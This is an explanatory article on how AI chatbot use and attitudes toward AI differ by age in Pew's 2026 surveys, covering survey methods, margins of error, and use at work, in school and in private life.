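# How AI use and opinions of AI differ by age in Pew's 2026 surveys

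## What Pew published and how its surveys work

In August 2026 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organization that studies public opinion, published *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The report found that 55% of US adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking in 2021. Yet 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which Pew published two months earlier.

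Percentages for a whole age group do not show whether the people who use AI are the same people who are wary of it. If 66% of a group use chatbots and 55% are mainly concerned about AI, the people who do both could make up as little as 21% of the group or as much as 55%. The two findings alone therefore cannot confirm that the heaviest users of AI are the ones growing most wary of it, although they seem to be.

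### The June report and the August analysis

The chatbot figure comes from the chapter on age in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report Pew published on June 17, 2026. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults for the report from February 17 to 23. The chapter compares four age groups on how often they use chatbots, what they use them for, and whether they expect AI to be good or bad for society and for themselves over the next 20 years.

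McClain and Park, who had worked on the June report, published the August analysis on August 18. It is much shorter than the June report and covers two questions from a later survey of 3,488 adults, which ran from June 22 to 28. For the concern question, Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. For the jobs question, it asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years. Jackson (2026), in *Weekly*, a Pew newsletter dated August 22, featured the August analysis and added no data on age and AI.

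The figures on use by age and concern by age therefore come from different surveys, four months apart. The June survey also recorded whether people use chatbots, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for it counts 1,919 users and 1,568 non-users among the respondents. But McClain and Park broke down the answers to the concern question by age and year, not by chatbot use.

### The American Trends Panel

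Both surveys drew their respondents from the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew mails invitations to a random sample of households from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses, and people cannot volunteer. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes a first survey, and Pew then invites that person to join the panel. The address list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew has recruited this way since 2018; before that, it dialed random telephone numbers.

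Pew adds new members every year to replace people who drop out and to bring in those who have just turned 18. Without these additions, the youngest age group would slowly empty as its members turned 30.

Random recruitment is important for findings about young adults. Many online polls are "opt-in", meaning they recruit through banner ads or social media and accept anyone who responds. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that such polls are especially likely to be wrong about young people and Hispanic adults. Polls that recruit offline and at random are generally immune to bogus respondents, though they have other difficulties (Pew Research Center, 2026).

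One of those difficulties is that most people do not take part. The cumulative response rate was about 3% for both the February and June surveys. The rate was much higher among panel members, who had already agreed to answer surveys. In February 5,119 of the 5,854 members Pew invited completed the survey (87%), and in June 3,488 of 4,069 did (86%). For the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues also give the earlier steps. Of the people Pew approached, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying 12%, 74%, 40% and 87% gives the cumulative rate of about 3%.

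When the response rate is low, the people who stay in a panel may differ from those who never joined, though a low rate alone does not make a survey wrong. Answering many surveys may also change how panel members think about the topics. Pew calls this panel conditioning and reports that most studies, including one of its own, find no serious effect on data quality.

The polling firm SSRS conducted the interviews for both surveys in English and Spanish on Pew's behalf. Nearly everyone answered online, but 189 people in February and 126 in June spoke to an interviewer by telephone, an option that keeps adults who do not use the internet in the sample. Respondents received $5 to $15 in February and $5 to $20 in June. Pew then checked for people who left many questions blank or always picked the first or last answer, and removed seven respondents in February and two in June.

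### Weighting and the four age groups

Pew gives each respondent a weight, which sets how much that person's answers count, so that the respondents together resemble the country. The weight starts from the person's chance of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights of the whole panel until the panel matches the adult population on a list of known characteristics, and repeats the adjustment for the people who completed each survey. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights so that no respondent counts for too much. Both surveys included extra Asian adults to allow more precise figures for a small group, and the weights return them to their true share.

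Most of the benchmarks come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They include detailed age categories, and age in combination with gender, education, and race and ethnicity. Others cover party affiliation, religion, volunteering, turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election, and how often people use the internet. The internet benchmark is useful here because a sample with too many heavy internet users would probably contain too many chatbot users. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the benchmarks don't cover. If the young people who stay on a survey panel are warier of AI than others of the same age, education and internet habits, the weighted results will still overstate how wary young people are.

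Pew reports results for four age groups: 18 to 29, 30 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 and over. The youngest group spans 12 years of age and the next spans 20, so a 31-year-old in a first job and a 48-year-old with grown children are averaged together. The groups' membership also changes as each birth cohort, the people born in the same span of years, gets older. Someone who was 27 in 2021 had moved into the 30-to-49 group by 2026, while people who were in middle or high school in 2021 had entered the youngest group. A change among "adults under 30" over several years can therefore reflect people changing their minds, new people entering the group, or both.

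### Margin of error and effective sample size

A sample rarely gives exactly the figure that interviews with every adult in the country would. The margin of error describes how far off it is likely to be. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a margin of plus or minus 3 points means that if the same survey were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within 3 points of the true figure. The margin widens as the number of respondents falls, so a single age group always has a wider margin than the full sample.

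Weighting also widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others gives less precise estimates than an equally weighted sample of the same size. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted, randomly chosen people who would give the same precision.

The June report contains a small case that shows the arithmetic. Only 127 respondents had heard or read nothing at all about AI, and Gottfried and colleagues put the effective size of that group at 97. The standard formula for the margin is

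margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of people who gave a certain answer, n is the effective sample size, and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95 samples in 100. With p at 0.5 and n at 97, the square root comes to 0.0508 and the margin to 0.0995, or 10.0 percentage points. The raw count of 127 would have given 8.7 points, so weighting costs this group a little over a point of precision. Half of these respondents were not sure what effect AI would have on society. The true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 60%.

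Pew sets p at 50% because that gives the widest margin. For an answer that 10% of a group chose, the margin is about three-fifths as wide.

Gottfried and colleagues list the number of respondents and the margin of error for each age group in the February survey. The June figures are in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), a health report based on the June survey. The effective sample sizes in the table are approximate because they come from solving the formula for sample size using the published margins.

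| Age group | Feb. 2026: respondents | Effective size | Margin (points) | June 2026: respondents | Effective size | Margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 723 | 520 | ±4.3 | 569 | 430 | ±4.7 |
| 30–49 | 1,774 | 1,420 | ±2.6 | 1,256 | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 50–64 | 1,323 | 1,140 | ±2.9 | 902 | 780 | ±3.5 |
| 65 and over | 1,290 | 1,070 | ±3.0 | 756 | 630 | ±3.9 |
| All adults | 5,119 | 3,750 | ±1.6 | 3,488 | 2,960 | ±1.8 |

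Adults under 30 are the smallest age group in both surveys. They also answer surveys less often than older people do, so pollsters give more weight to those who do answer, which reduces this group's effective sample size the most. Pew's figures are therefore least precise for the age group whose results are most puzzling.

### How large a difference has to be

The margin of error on the gap between two age groups is wider than the margin for either group alone, because both groups' figures are uncertain. Since the groups consist of different people, the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. In the June survey, the margins are 4.7 points for people under 30 and 3.1 points for people aged 30 to 49, which gives a margin of about 5.6 points on the gap between them. A smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

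| Groups compared | Smallest clear gap, Feb. 2026 | Smallest clear gap, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 and 30–49 | 5.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 18–29 and 50–64 | 5.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 18–29 and 65 and over | 5.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 30–49 and 50–64 | 3.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 30–49 and 65 and over | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 50–64 and 65 and over | 4.2 points | 5.2 points |

These thresholds explain some of Pew's wording. McClain and Park describe concern among under-30s as "on par" with concern among people aged 30 to 49 and people 65 and over. The published percentages differ by four points in each case, which is too little to separate the groups. The word "majority" is also only just justified, because with a margin of 4.7 points, a result of 55% is compatible with a true figure from about 50% to about 60%.

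The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. The June 2025 survey behind Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) included 761 adults under 30, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Combined with the 4.7-point margin from June 2026, this means that a change in this group must be at least 6.3 points to be clear. The share of under-30s who were mainly concerned rose by eight points in that year, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The thresholds for the older groups are 4.0 points for ages 30 to 49, 4.7 for ages 50 to 64, and 5.0 for those 65 and over.

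A different rule applies when both figures come from the same people, for instance the shares of under-30s who expect AI to do harm and to do good. Each respondent can give only one answer, so if one share is too high, the other tends to be too low. Pew's rule of thumb is that the margin of error for such a gap is about twice the ordinary margin, or about 8.6 points for under-30s in February. This is a cautious estimate, because the margin is smaller when many people choose a third answer such as "equally positive and negative" or "not sure".

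These thresholds are all approximate. Pew publishes whole percentages, so an apparent gap of five points may be anything from just over four to just under six. In February, for example, under-30s led the 30-to-49 group in chatbot use by five points, right at the threshold, and Gottfried and colleagues treat the two groups as level. Four age groups also make six pairs on every question, and where no real difference exists, about one comparison in 20 will still pass the test by chance. For that reason, Pew Research Center advises readers to trust a pattern across several polls over a jump between two. The concern question allows this, since it has results for every year from 2021 to 2026.

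## How much each age group uses AI

A person may use a chatbot occasionally or every day, use AI inside a product such as a search engine or a doorbell, or only have heard of AI. In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 had heard far more about chatbots than older people had. But adults aged 30 to 49 were about as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots daily, and they owned more of the household devices Pew asked about.

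### Occasional and daily chatbot use

Pew asked every respondent whether they ever use a chatbot, then asked the 2,605 who said yes how often they use one. The options ranged from "almost constantly" to "less often" than several times a week. Anyone who answered "about once a day" or more often counts as a daily user.

| Age group | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Use one several times a day or more | Daily users as a share of all users |
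| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 21% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 23% | 56% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 13% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 4% | 30% |
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 16% | 49% |

The first three columns of percentages come from Gottfried and colleagues. The last column is daily users divided by all users, so for under-30s it is 31 ÷ 66, or 47%.

It is hard to tell whether adults under 30 or those aged 30 to 49 use chatbots more. The younger group's lead in ever using one is of borderline statistical significance, and its three-point deficit in daily use could easily be due to chance. The difference is clearer among chatbot users, as 56% of those aged 30 to 49 use them daily, compared with 47% of those under 30. The margin of error on that nine-point gap is about six points, so the gap is probably real. Of all adults under 30, 35% use chatbots, but not daily,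 compared with 27% of all adults aged 30 to 49.

The youngest adults use chatbots far more than people over 50, but only as heavily as people in their 30s and 40s. If the two younger groups hold different opinions about AI, how much they use chatbots cannot fully explain the difference.

Frequency is also a crude measure of how much someone uses a chatbot, because a person who asks one question a day and a person who works with a chatbot for six hours both count as daily users. The youngest users do stand out on at least one other measure, which is whether they have built their own AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a May 2026 Elon University survey of 1,505 adults, 1,163 of whom used large language models, the systems that power chatbots. Among these users, 36% of those aged 18 to 29 had built an agent,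 compared with 20% across all ages.

### Growth since 2024

Chatbot use rose in every age group between August 2024 and February 2026. It rose by 20 points among people aged 30 to 49, by 17 points among those aged 50 to 64, and by 11 points among both those under 30 and those 65 and over. As a result, the under-30s' lead over the 30-to-49 group shrank from 14 points to five, while their lead over the oldest group stayed at 43 points.

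| Age group | Any chatbot, 2024 | Any chatbot, 2026 | ChatGPT, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2024 | ChatGPT, 2025 | ChatGPT, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

These comparisons are less reliable because Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot in 2024 to whether they "ever use" one in 2026. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and never went back could truthfully say yes in 2024 and no in 2026. The new wording should therefore lower the 2026 figures and make growth look smaller than it was. The effect is probably largest among under-30s, since more of them had tried a chatbot by 2024 and could have stopped.

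Pew also put the question to everyone in 2026, whereas in 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots and counted the 28% who had heard nothing as non-users. Someone who used Copilot at work but did not recognize the word "chatbot" would have been counted as a non-user in 2024 and could be counted as a user in 2026. This would make growth look larger than it was, mainly among older people, although few people are likely to use a chatbot without having heard of chatbots.

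Neither change is likely to explain a rise of 17 or 20 points. Gottfried and colleagues also report a rise on a question that Pew did not reword. The share of adults who think they interact with AI at least several times a day went from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026. The ranking of the age groups by growth is less certain than the growth itself.

*Appendix* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the set of tables at the end of the June report, gives ChatGPT use by age for each year since 2023. From 2023 to 2025, when the question's wording stayed the same, use rose by 25 points among under-30s, more than in any other group. Older people began catching up over the following year, when use rose by 14, 12 and nine points in the three older groups but by only three points among under-30s. The wording changed between 2025 and 2026 here too, so some of the slowdown among young adults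 may come from people who had tried ChatGPT and no longer use it.

ChatGPT is the most used chatbot in every age group. About nine in ten chatbot users under 65 use it, as do about eight in ten of those 65 and over. Google's Gemini is next among adults under 50, used by 30% of under-30s and 34% of people aged 30 to 49. Microsoft's Copilot is used by 17% of under-30s and 22% of the 30-to-49 group, and Meta AI by 14% and 17%. No more than one in ten people in any age group use Grok or Claude. Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters, has the youngest following, with 7% of under-30s using it, compared with 3% of people aged 30 to 49 and 1% of those over 50. Pew asked only half the sample about each brand other than ChatGPT, so most of these small differences between age groups mean little.

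### AI in search engines and household devices

Many people who never use a chatbot still read AI-written text. Google and other search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults say they read these summaries.

| Age group | Read AI search summaries | Smartwatch | Smart speaker | AI doorbell | AI vacuum | AI thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 72% | 44% | 33% | 18% | 9% | 7% |
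| 30–49 | 68% | 44% | 41% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 35% | 36% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 38% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Counting people who read AI search summaries raises AI use mostly among older people. In the two groups over 50, the share who read these summaries is 15 to 17 points higher than the share who use chatbots, while under 50 the difference is only six or seven points. This may be because the summaries appear during ordinary searches, so people don't have to open an account or learn anything new.

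AI devices, however, are more common among people aged 30 to 49 than among under-30s, by eight points for smart speakers and thermostats, six for vacuums and five for doorbells. Under-30s are no more likely than people 65 and over to have a thermostat or vacuum that uses AI. Money is probably part of the reason, since 22% of upper-income adults have an AI thermostat, compared with 7% of lower-income adults. For smart speakers, the figures are 46% and 27%. Housing probably matters too, since people who rent or live with their parents seldom choose the thermostat.

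Owning one of these devices shows little about a person's experience of AI. Pew's questions about smartwatches and smart speakers did not mention AI features. For each of the other three devices, such as thermostats, Pew first asked whether people had one, then explained what an AI version does and asked whether theirs was one.

### Awareness and confidence

The age gap is widest in how much people have heard about chatbots. Among people under 30, 66% have heard a lot about them, compared with 52% of those aged 30 to 49, 35% of those aged 50 to 64, and 20% of those 65 and over. The gap is smaller for AI in general, at 61%, 52%, 43% and 36%. Three in ten people 65 and over have heard nothing about chatbots, but only 6% have heard nothing about AI. Many older Americans evidently know AI as a subject in the news rather than as a product they could use.

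Young adults are also more confident in their ability to use chatbots. Among under-30s, 31% are extremely or very confident, compared with 23%, 12% and 6% in the older groups. These percentages include non-users, who aren't counted as confident, so part of the gap exists because younger adults are more likely to use chatbots. Among users alone, the shares are about 47%, 38%, 29% and 26%, from youngest to oldest.

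Users under 30 are more confident than users aged 30 to 49, although a smaller share of them use chatbots every day. Only about one in ten users under 30 say they are not too confident or not at all confident. Young adults' wariness of AI is therefore unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with chatbots.

### How accurately people report their own use

All of these figures rely on people noticing that they are using AI. Pew also asked people for "just your impression" of how often they interact with AI, and 51% of adults said at least once a day. That is more than double the 24% who use a chatbot daily, so many people must have had products other than chatbots in mind.

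It is hard to know which products respondents had in mind. When Pew asked what type of AI first comes to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, 3% named search engines and 2% named virtual assistants. Someone who thinks of AI as ChatGPT may not count reading the summary at the top of a search page as using AI. In addition, 10% of adults, and 14% of those 65 and over, were not sure whether they read AI search summaries.

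Other surveys have the same problem. In AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 60% of adults had used AI to search for information. A news report on the polling, carried by Florida Politics, noted that this might be an undercount because people can't always tell when AI has selected what they see online. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarizes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 21.6% of adults in households that used AI felt they controlled when they were using it.

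The age gap can be much smaller when a poll asks about "AI" instead of chatbots. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers a November 2025 poll that asked 1,090 adults about using "AI" for personal activities. Half of people 60 and over said they did so at least occasionally, as did 73% of adults under 30. Three months later, Pew found that 23% of people 65 and over and 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots. The older age brackets differ, but adding people aged 60 to 64 to Pew's oldest group would not bring it close to 50%. Daily use among all adults was similar in the two surveys (21% for NORC, 24% for Pew), which suggests that the broader term mainly adds occasional users, many of them older.

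More recent surveys give higher figures, though only part of the difference is growth. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had used AI in the past week rose from 52% in February to 65% in May. In May, the share was 78% for ages 18 to 34, 70% for ages 35 to 54, and 51% for those 55 and over, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. But Edison's February figure was already higher than Pew's from the same month, when 49% of adults said they ever use a chatbot and 34% said they use one several times a week or more. Edison asks about a list of named platforms, which may remind people of products they would otherwise forget. Its figures suggest that use has grown since Pew's survey, but by less than the gap between Pew's 49% and Edison's 65%.

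| Survey | What counts as use | Share by age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Ever using a chatbot | 18–29: 66%; 30–49: 61%; 50–64: 42%; 65+: 23% |
| PPC Land, on Edison's May 2026 survey | Using an AI platform in the past week | 18–34: 78%; 35–54: 70%; 55+: 51% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Using AI at least occasionally for personal activities | 18–29: 73%; 30–44: 65%; 45–59: 66%; 60+: 50% |
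| USAFacts, on the June 2025 Census Bureau survey | Anyone in the household using AI in the past two months | 25–39: 62.6%; 40–54: 65.2%; 55+: 45.4% |

Estimates of daily use vary even more. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, used polls by Ipsos and the research group Epoch AI that counted the days on which people used AI. The share who used it on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew's figure for daily use was already 24% in February. The gap may arise because people asked "about how often" they use a chatbot can describe a typical busy week, which is harder to do when counting days. Epoch AI warns in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) that later changes in its wording may affect the answers. To catch careless answers, it lists a fictitious AI service and removes anyone who claims to use it.

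Pew's 31% and 34% are therefore better for comparing age groups than for counting daily users. Everyone in the survey answered the same question, and nearly everyone under 50 had heard of chatbots, so unfamiliarity with the word is unlikely to explain why the two younger groups had similar results. The figures for people 65 and over are less reliable because many of them do not know the word and may use AI under another name.

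The youngest adults do not consistently use AI the most in the other surveys either. In the Census Bureau data, people aged 40 to 54 were slightly more likely than those aged 25 to 39 to live in a household that used AI, though their teenage children's use may have raised that figure. Too few people under 25 responded to give a separate result. NORC found higher use among people aged 30 to 44 (61%) than among those under 30 (54%) in April 2025, but by November the younger group was ahead.

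## Where people meet AI: work, school and private life

Pew's February survey also asked adults about nine uses of chatbots. For most of them, adults under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 gave similar answers, as they did on how often they use chatbots. The clearest exception is emotional support, which 20% of adults under 30 and 13% of those aged 30 to 49 get from chatbots.

| Use of chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
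| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| Tasks at work (employed adults only) | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 34% | 34% | 18% | 5% |
| Fun or entertainment | 33% | 36% | 20% | 7% |
| Diet and fitness information | 30% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
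| News | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

These figures, from Gottfried and colleagues, are shares of everyone in each age group, including people who never use a chatbot, except that the row on work covers only people with jobs.

### Work

Pew's figures for chatbot use at work cover only employed people, meaning those working full or part time for pay at the time of the survey. If Pew had included everyone, students and retirees would have counted as people who don't use chatbots at work, and the figures would have partly measured who has a job. For example, if a fifth of people 65 and over were employed, the 18% in the table would fall to less than 4% of the whole age group.

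Limiting the question to workers also widens the margins of error, so the two-point difference between workers under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 could be due to chance. The drop to 29% among workers aged 50 to 64 is too large for that.

According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page where the polling company Gallup tracks workplace use, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year as of August 2026. In the same data, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Pew's figure is below 53% in every age group, probably because Gallup asked about AI in general and asked six months later than Pew.

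Gallup's figures show that AI use depends heavily on the job. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Gallup does not break these figures down by age, but a young person working in a shop or restaurant has fewer occasions to use AI than an older person working in an office, regardless of their opinions of it.

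Two other surveys from 2026 compare age groups, and in both the youngest workers trail people in mid-career. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 20,275 workers who took a Northeastern University survey that summer. Among workers aged 25 to 44, 39% used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The share was 28% for ages 45 to 64 and 25% for ages 18 to 24. Pew's youngest group combines 18-to-24-year-olds with people in their late 20s, so its 41% may be an average of two quite different figures.

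However, workers can use AI without saving time, and the Northeastern survey recruited its respondents online without random sampling. Lazer and colleagues also found that time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. Many workers under 25 have not finished their education, and few hold senior positions.

Lin (2026), in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*, reported on a survey of more than 1,800 US white-collar workers by the research firm Seramount. In their current jobs, 58% of workers aged 29 and younger used AI, compared with 63% of millennials, 67% of Generation X and 60% of baby boomers. These figures don't show the steep decline with age found in Pew's surveys. Part of that decline may therefore come from the kinds of jobs older people hold, although baby boomers who still work in offices may be unusually comfortable with technology.

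The youngest workers in the Seramount survey were also far less eager than their older colleagues to build AI skills. Lin connects this with a fear that colleagues will think less of them for using AI, and cites research suggesting that the fear is justified. Young workers themselves also seem to think less of AI-assisted work. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, 69% of those with jobs said they would trust work more if it was done without AI, while 28% chose work done with AI's help.

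People mostly use AI at work for fairly ordinary tasks. Among employees who use it, Gallup found that 51% use it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 39% for general help or problem-solving. Only 16% use it for coding. A later Gallup article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing than before, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or in the mental effort their work takes.

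### School

Pew's list of chatbot uses for adults doesn't include schoolwork. A 20-year-old who asks ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem might be counted as searching for information, or might not be counted at all. Since many adults under 30 are students, the list probably leaves out one of their main reasons for using chatbots.

Pew asked teenagers about schoolwork in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The research company Ipsos surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents from September 25 to October 9, 2025. It reached the teenagers through parents who belonged to its survey panel. The margin of error is 3.3 points.

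The teenagers used chatbots about as much as adults under 30 surveyed a few months later. Some 64% of the teenagers used them, and about three in ten did so daily. Only about half of their parents thought their child used chatbots.

Just over half of all teenagers (54%) had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, nearly as many as had used them to search for information (57%). One in ten teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little. Research and math problems were more common uses than editing, which 35% had tried. About a quarter of all teenagers found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, another 25% somewhat helpful, and only 3% of little or no help.

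Some 59% of teenagers also said that students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, including about a third who said it happens extremely or very often. Only 14% said it happens rarely or never. McClain and colleagues asked what other students do, so the answers reflect how common teenagers think cheating is, not how many of them cheat. Among those who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% said cheating happened regularly. They may see more of it, or they may have a less precise idea of what their classmates are doing.

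Despite this, teenagers were fairly hopeful about AI. Over the next 20 years, 36% expected it to affect them personally in a positive way and 15% in a negative way. They were more evenly divided about its effect on society, with 31% expecting a positive effect and 26% a negative one. In February, more adults under 30 expected a negative effect than a positive one, both for themselves and for society. The two surveys used different panels and were more than four months apart, but the difference is too large for sampling error to explain. Heavy chatbot use evidently does not make every group of young people pessimistic.

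Of the teenagers who expected AI to harm society, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, concerns close to their own experience of school. A quarter mentioned jobs. Those who expected AI to do good most often said it would make life better or easier.

College students use AI for their courses at a similar rate. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, surveyed 3,801 students and found that 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly, including about one in five who used it daily (*AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*). Only 13% never used it for schoolwork (Price, 2026, *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies*). The students came from an opt-in panel, so these percentages are less certain than those for teenagers.

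Students mostly described using AI to learn or to check their work. Some 64% used it at least weekly for help with coursework they didn't understand, 60% to check answers and 54% to edit their writing, while 36% used it that often to write papers. Nearly nine in ten of those who used AI at least monthly said understanding complex material was an important reason, and large majorities also wanted to save time and get better grades. Students who rarely or never used it most often cited ethical concerns, ahead of school rules and privacy, and few said they didn't know how to use it.

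### Private life

Older adults use chatbots less than younger adults for every private purpose Pew asked about, mainly because fewer of them use chatbots at all. Dividing the share of an age group that uses chatbots for a given purpose by the share that uses them at all gives a rough estimate of how common that purpose is among the group's chatbot users.

| Share of chatbot users who use them for | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
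| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 82% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 52% | 56% | 43% | 22% |
| Fun or entertainment | 50% | 59% | 48% | 30% |
| Medical advice | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| Emotional support or advice | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| News | 23% | 28% | 31% | 35% |
| Companionship | 11% | 10% | 5% | 4% |

A 70-year-old who uses chatbots is about as likely as a 25-year-old user to ask for medical advice, and probably more likely to ask for news. Older users are less likely to make images or use chatbots for entertainment. The figures for people 65 and over are the least precise because they come from small percentages that Pew had rounded.

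Using chatbots for emotional support is more closely tied to age than any other use on the list. About three in ten chatbot users under 30 use them for this, compared with two in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and one in ten of those over 50. Using them for companionship is much rarer, and the two groups under 50 hardly differ. Many young people who ask a chatbot for advice when they are upset apparently do not think of it as company.

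Teenagers do not continue the trend. McClain and colleagues found that only 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. More had used them for fun, at 47%, compared with 33% of adults under 30. The lower figure for emotional support may be accurate, or teenagers may have been reluctant to admit to this use in a survey their parents had signed them up for.

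Young adults are wary of AI, but they must be choosing a good part of their use, because no teacher or employer makes anyone ask a chatbot for comfort or create pictures with it.

### Chosen and required use

People who use AI because a teacher or employer expects it may well dislike it. If many young adults were in that position, it would not be surprising for them as a group to use AI a lot and also be very concerned about it. Pew's figures do not separate required from voluntary use, and evidence from other sources is patchy.

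More college students say their school discourages or bans AI than say it encourages it. In the Lumina survey, 42% said their school discouraged AI and 11% said it prohibited it, while 35% said it encouraged AI within limits and 7% said it encouraged free use. Since 57% of students used AI weekly and 53% attended schools that discouraged or banned it, at least 10% must have used it weekly at such schools. Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) concludes that a school's position influences how often its students use AI and how prepared they feel to use it after graduation. But students in technology and business, who use AI the most, also tend to say that their schools encourage it, so field of study may explain some of the connection.

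Younger students are more likely than before to be allowed to use AI for schoolwork. Gallup found that the share of schoolchildren whose school had rules on AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. Among those whose school had a policy, 65% could use AI for schoolwork, at least for some assignments or teachers, up from 55%. Only 28% said their school gave them AI tools, so it is unlikely that most of them used AI because a teacher told them to.

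Even without a rule requiring it, students may feel they have to use AI if they believe that most of the classmates they compete with for grades use chatbots. The surveys show that teenagers think cheating is common and that college students want better grades, but they don't show how many students use AI reluctantly for those reasons.

Estimates of how many workers must use AI vary widely. *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026*, from the business website Founder Reports, puts the share at 6%, based on the site's own survey of 2,078 US workers. A survey by the website Omni Calculator found that 22% of respondents had official AI tools they were expected to use, while 42% had approved tools that were optional. "Expected" is a looser standard than "required", which may account for much of the difference. Both figures may be unreliable. In the Founder Reports survey, 89% of workers had used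 AI for work, compared with 53% in Gallup's data, which suggests that the Founder Reports sample contained too many AI users.

Neither website gives results by age, but Omni Calculator found that 36% of senior leaders had tools they were expected to use, compared with 19% of employees without managerial duties. If that is right, young workers are less likely than their bosses to be under formal pressure to use them.

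Many workers are neither required nor forbidden to use AI. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) describe a Home Depot employee who uses AI at the store, although the company hasn't asked for it or tried to stop it. Gallup found that, at organizations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. Employers can expect more work even where they don't require people to use AI. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it.

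Offering people an AI tool often isn't enough to get them to use it. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand (Fortune, 2026). *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that 13 of the instructors whose comments it analyzed (52%) described uneven or lower-than-expected use by their students. One had found that students ignored tools unless the course required them or gave bonus points for using them. Some students were instead using other AI tools that they already considered good enough.

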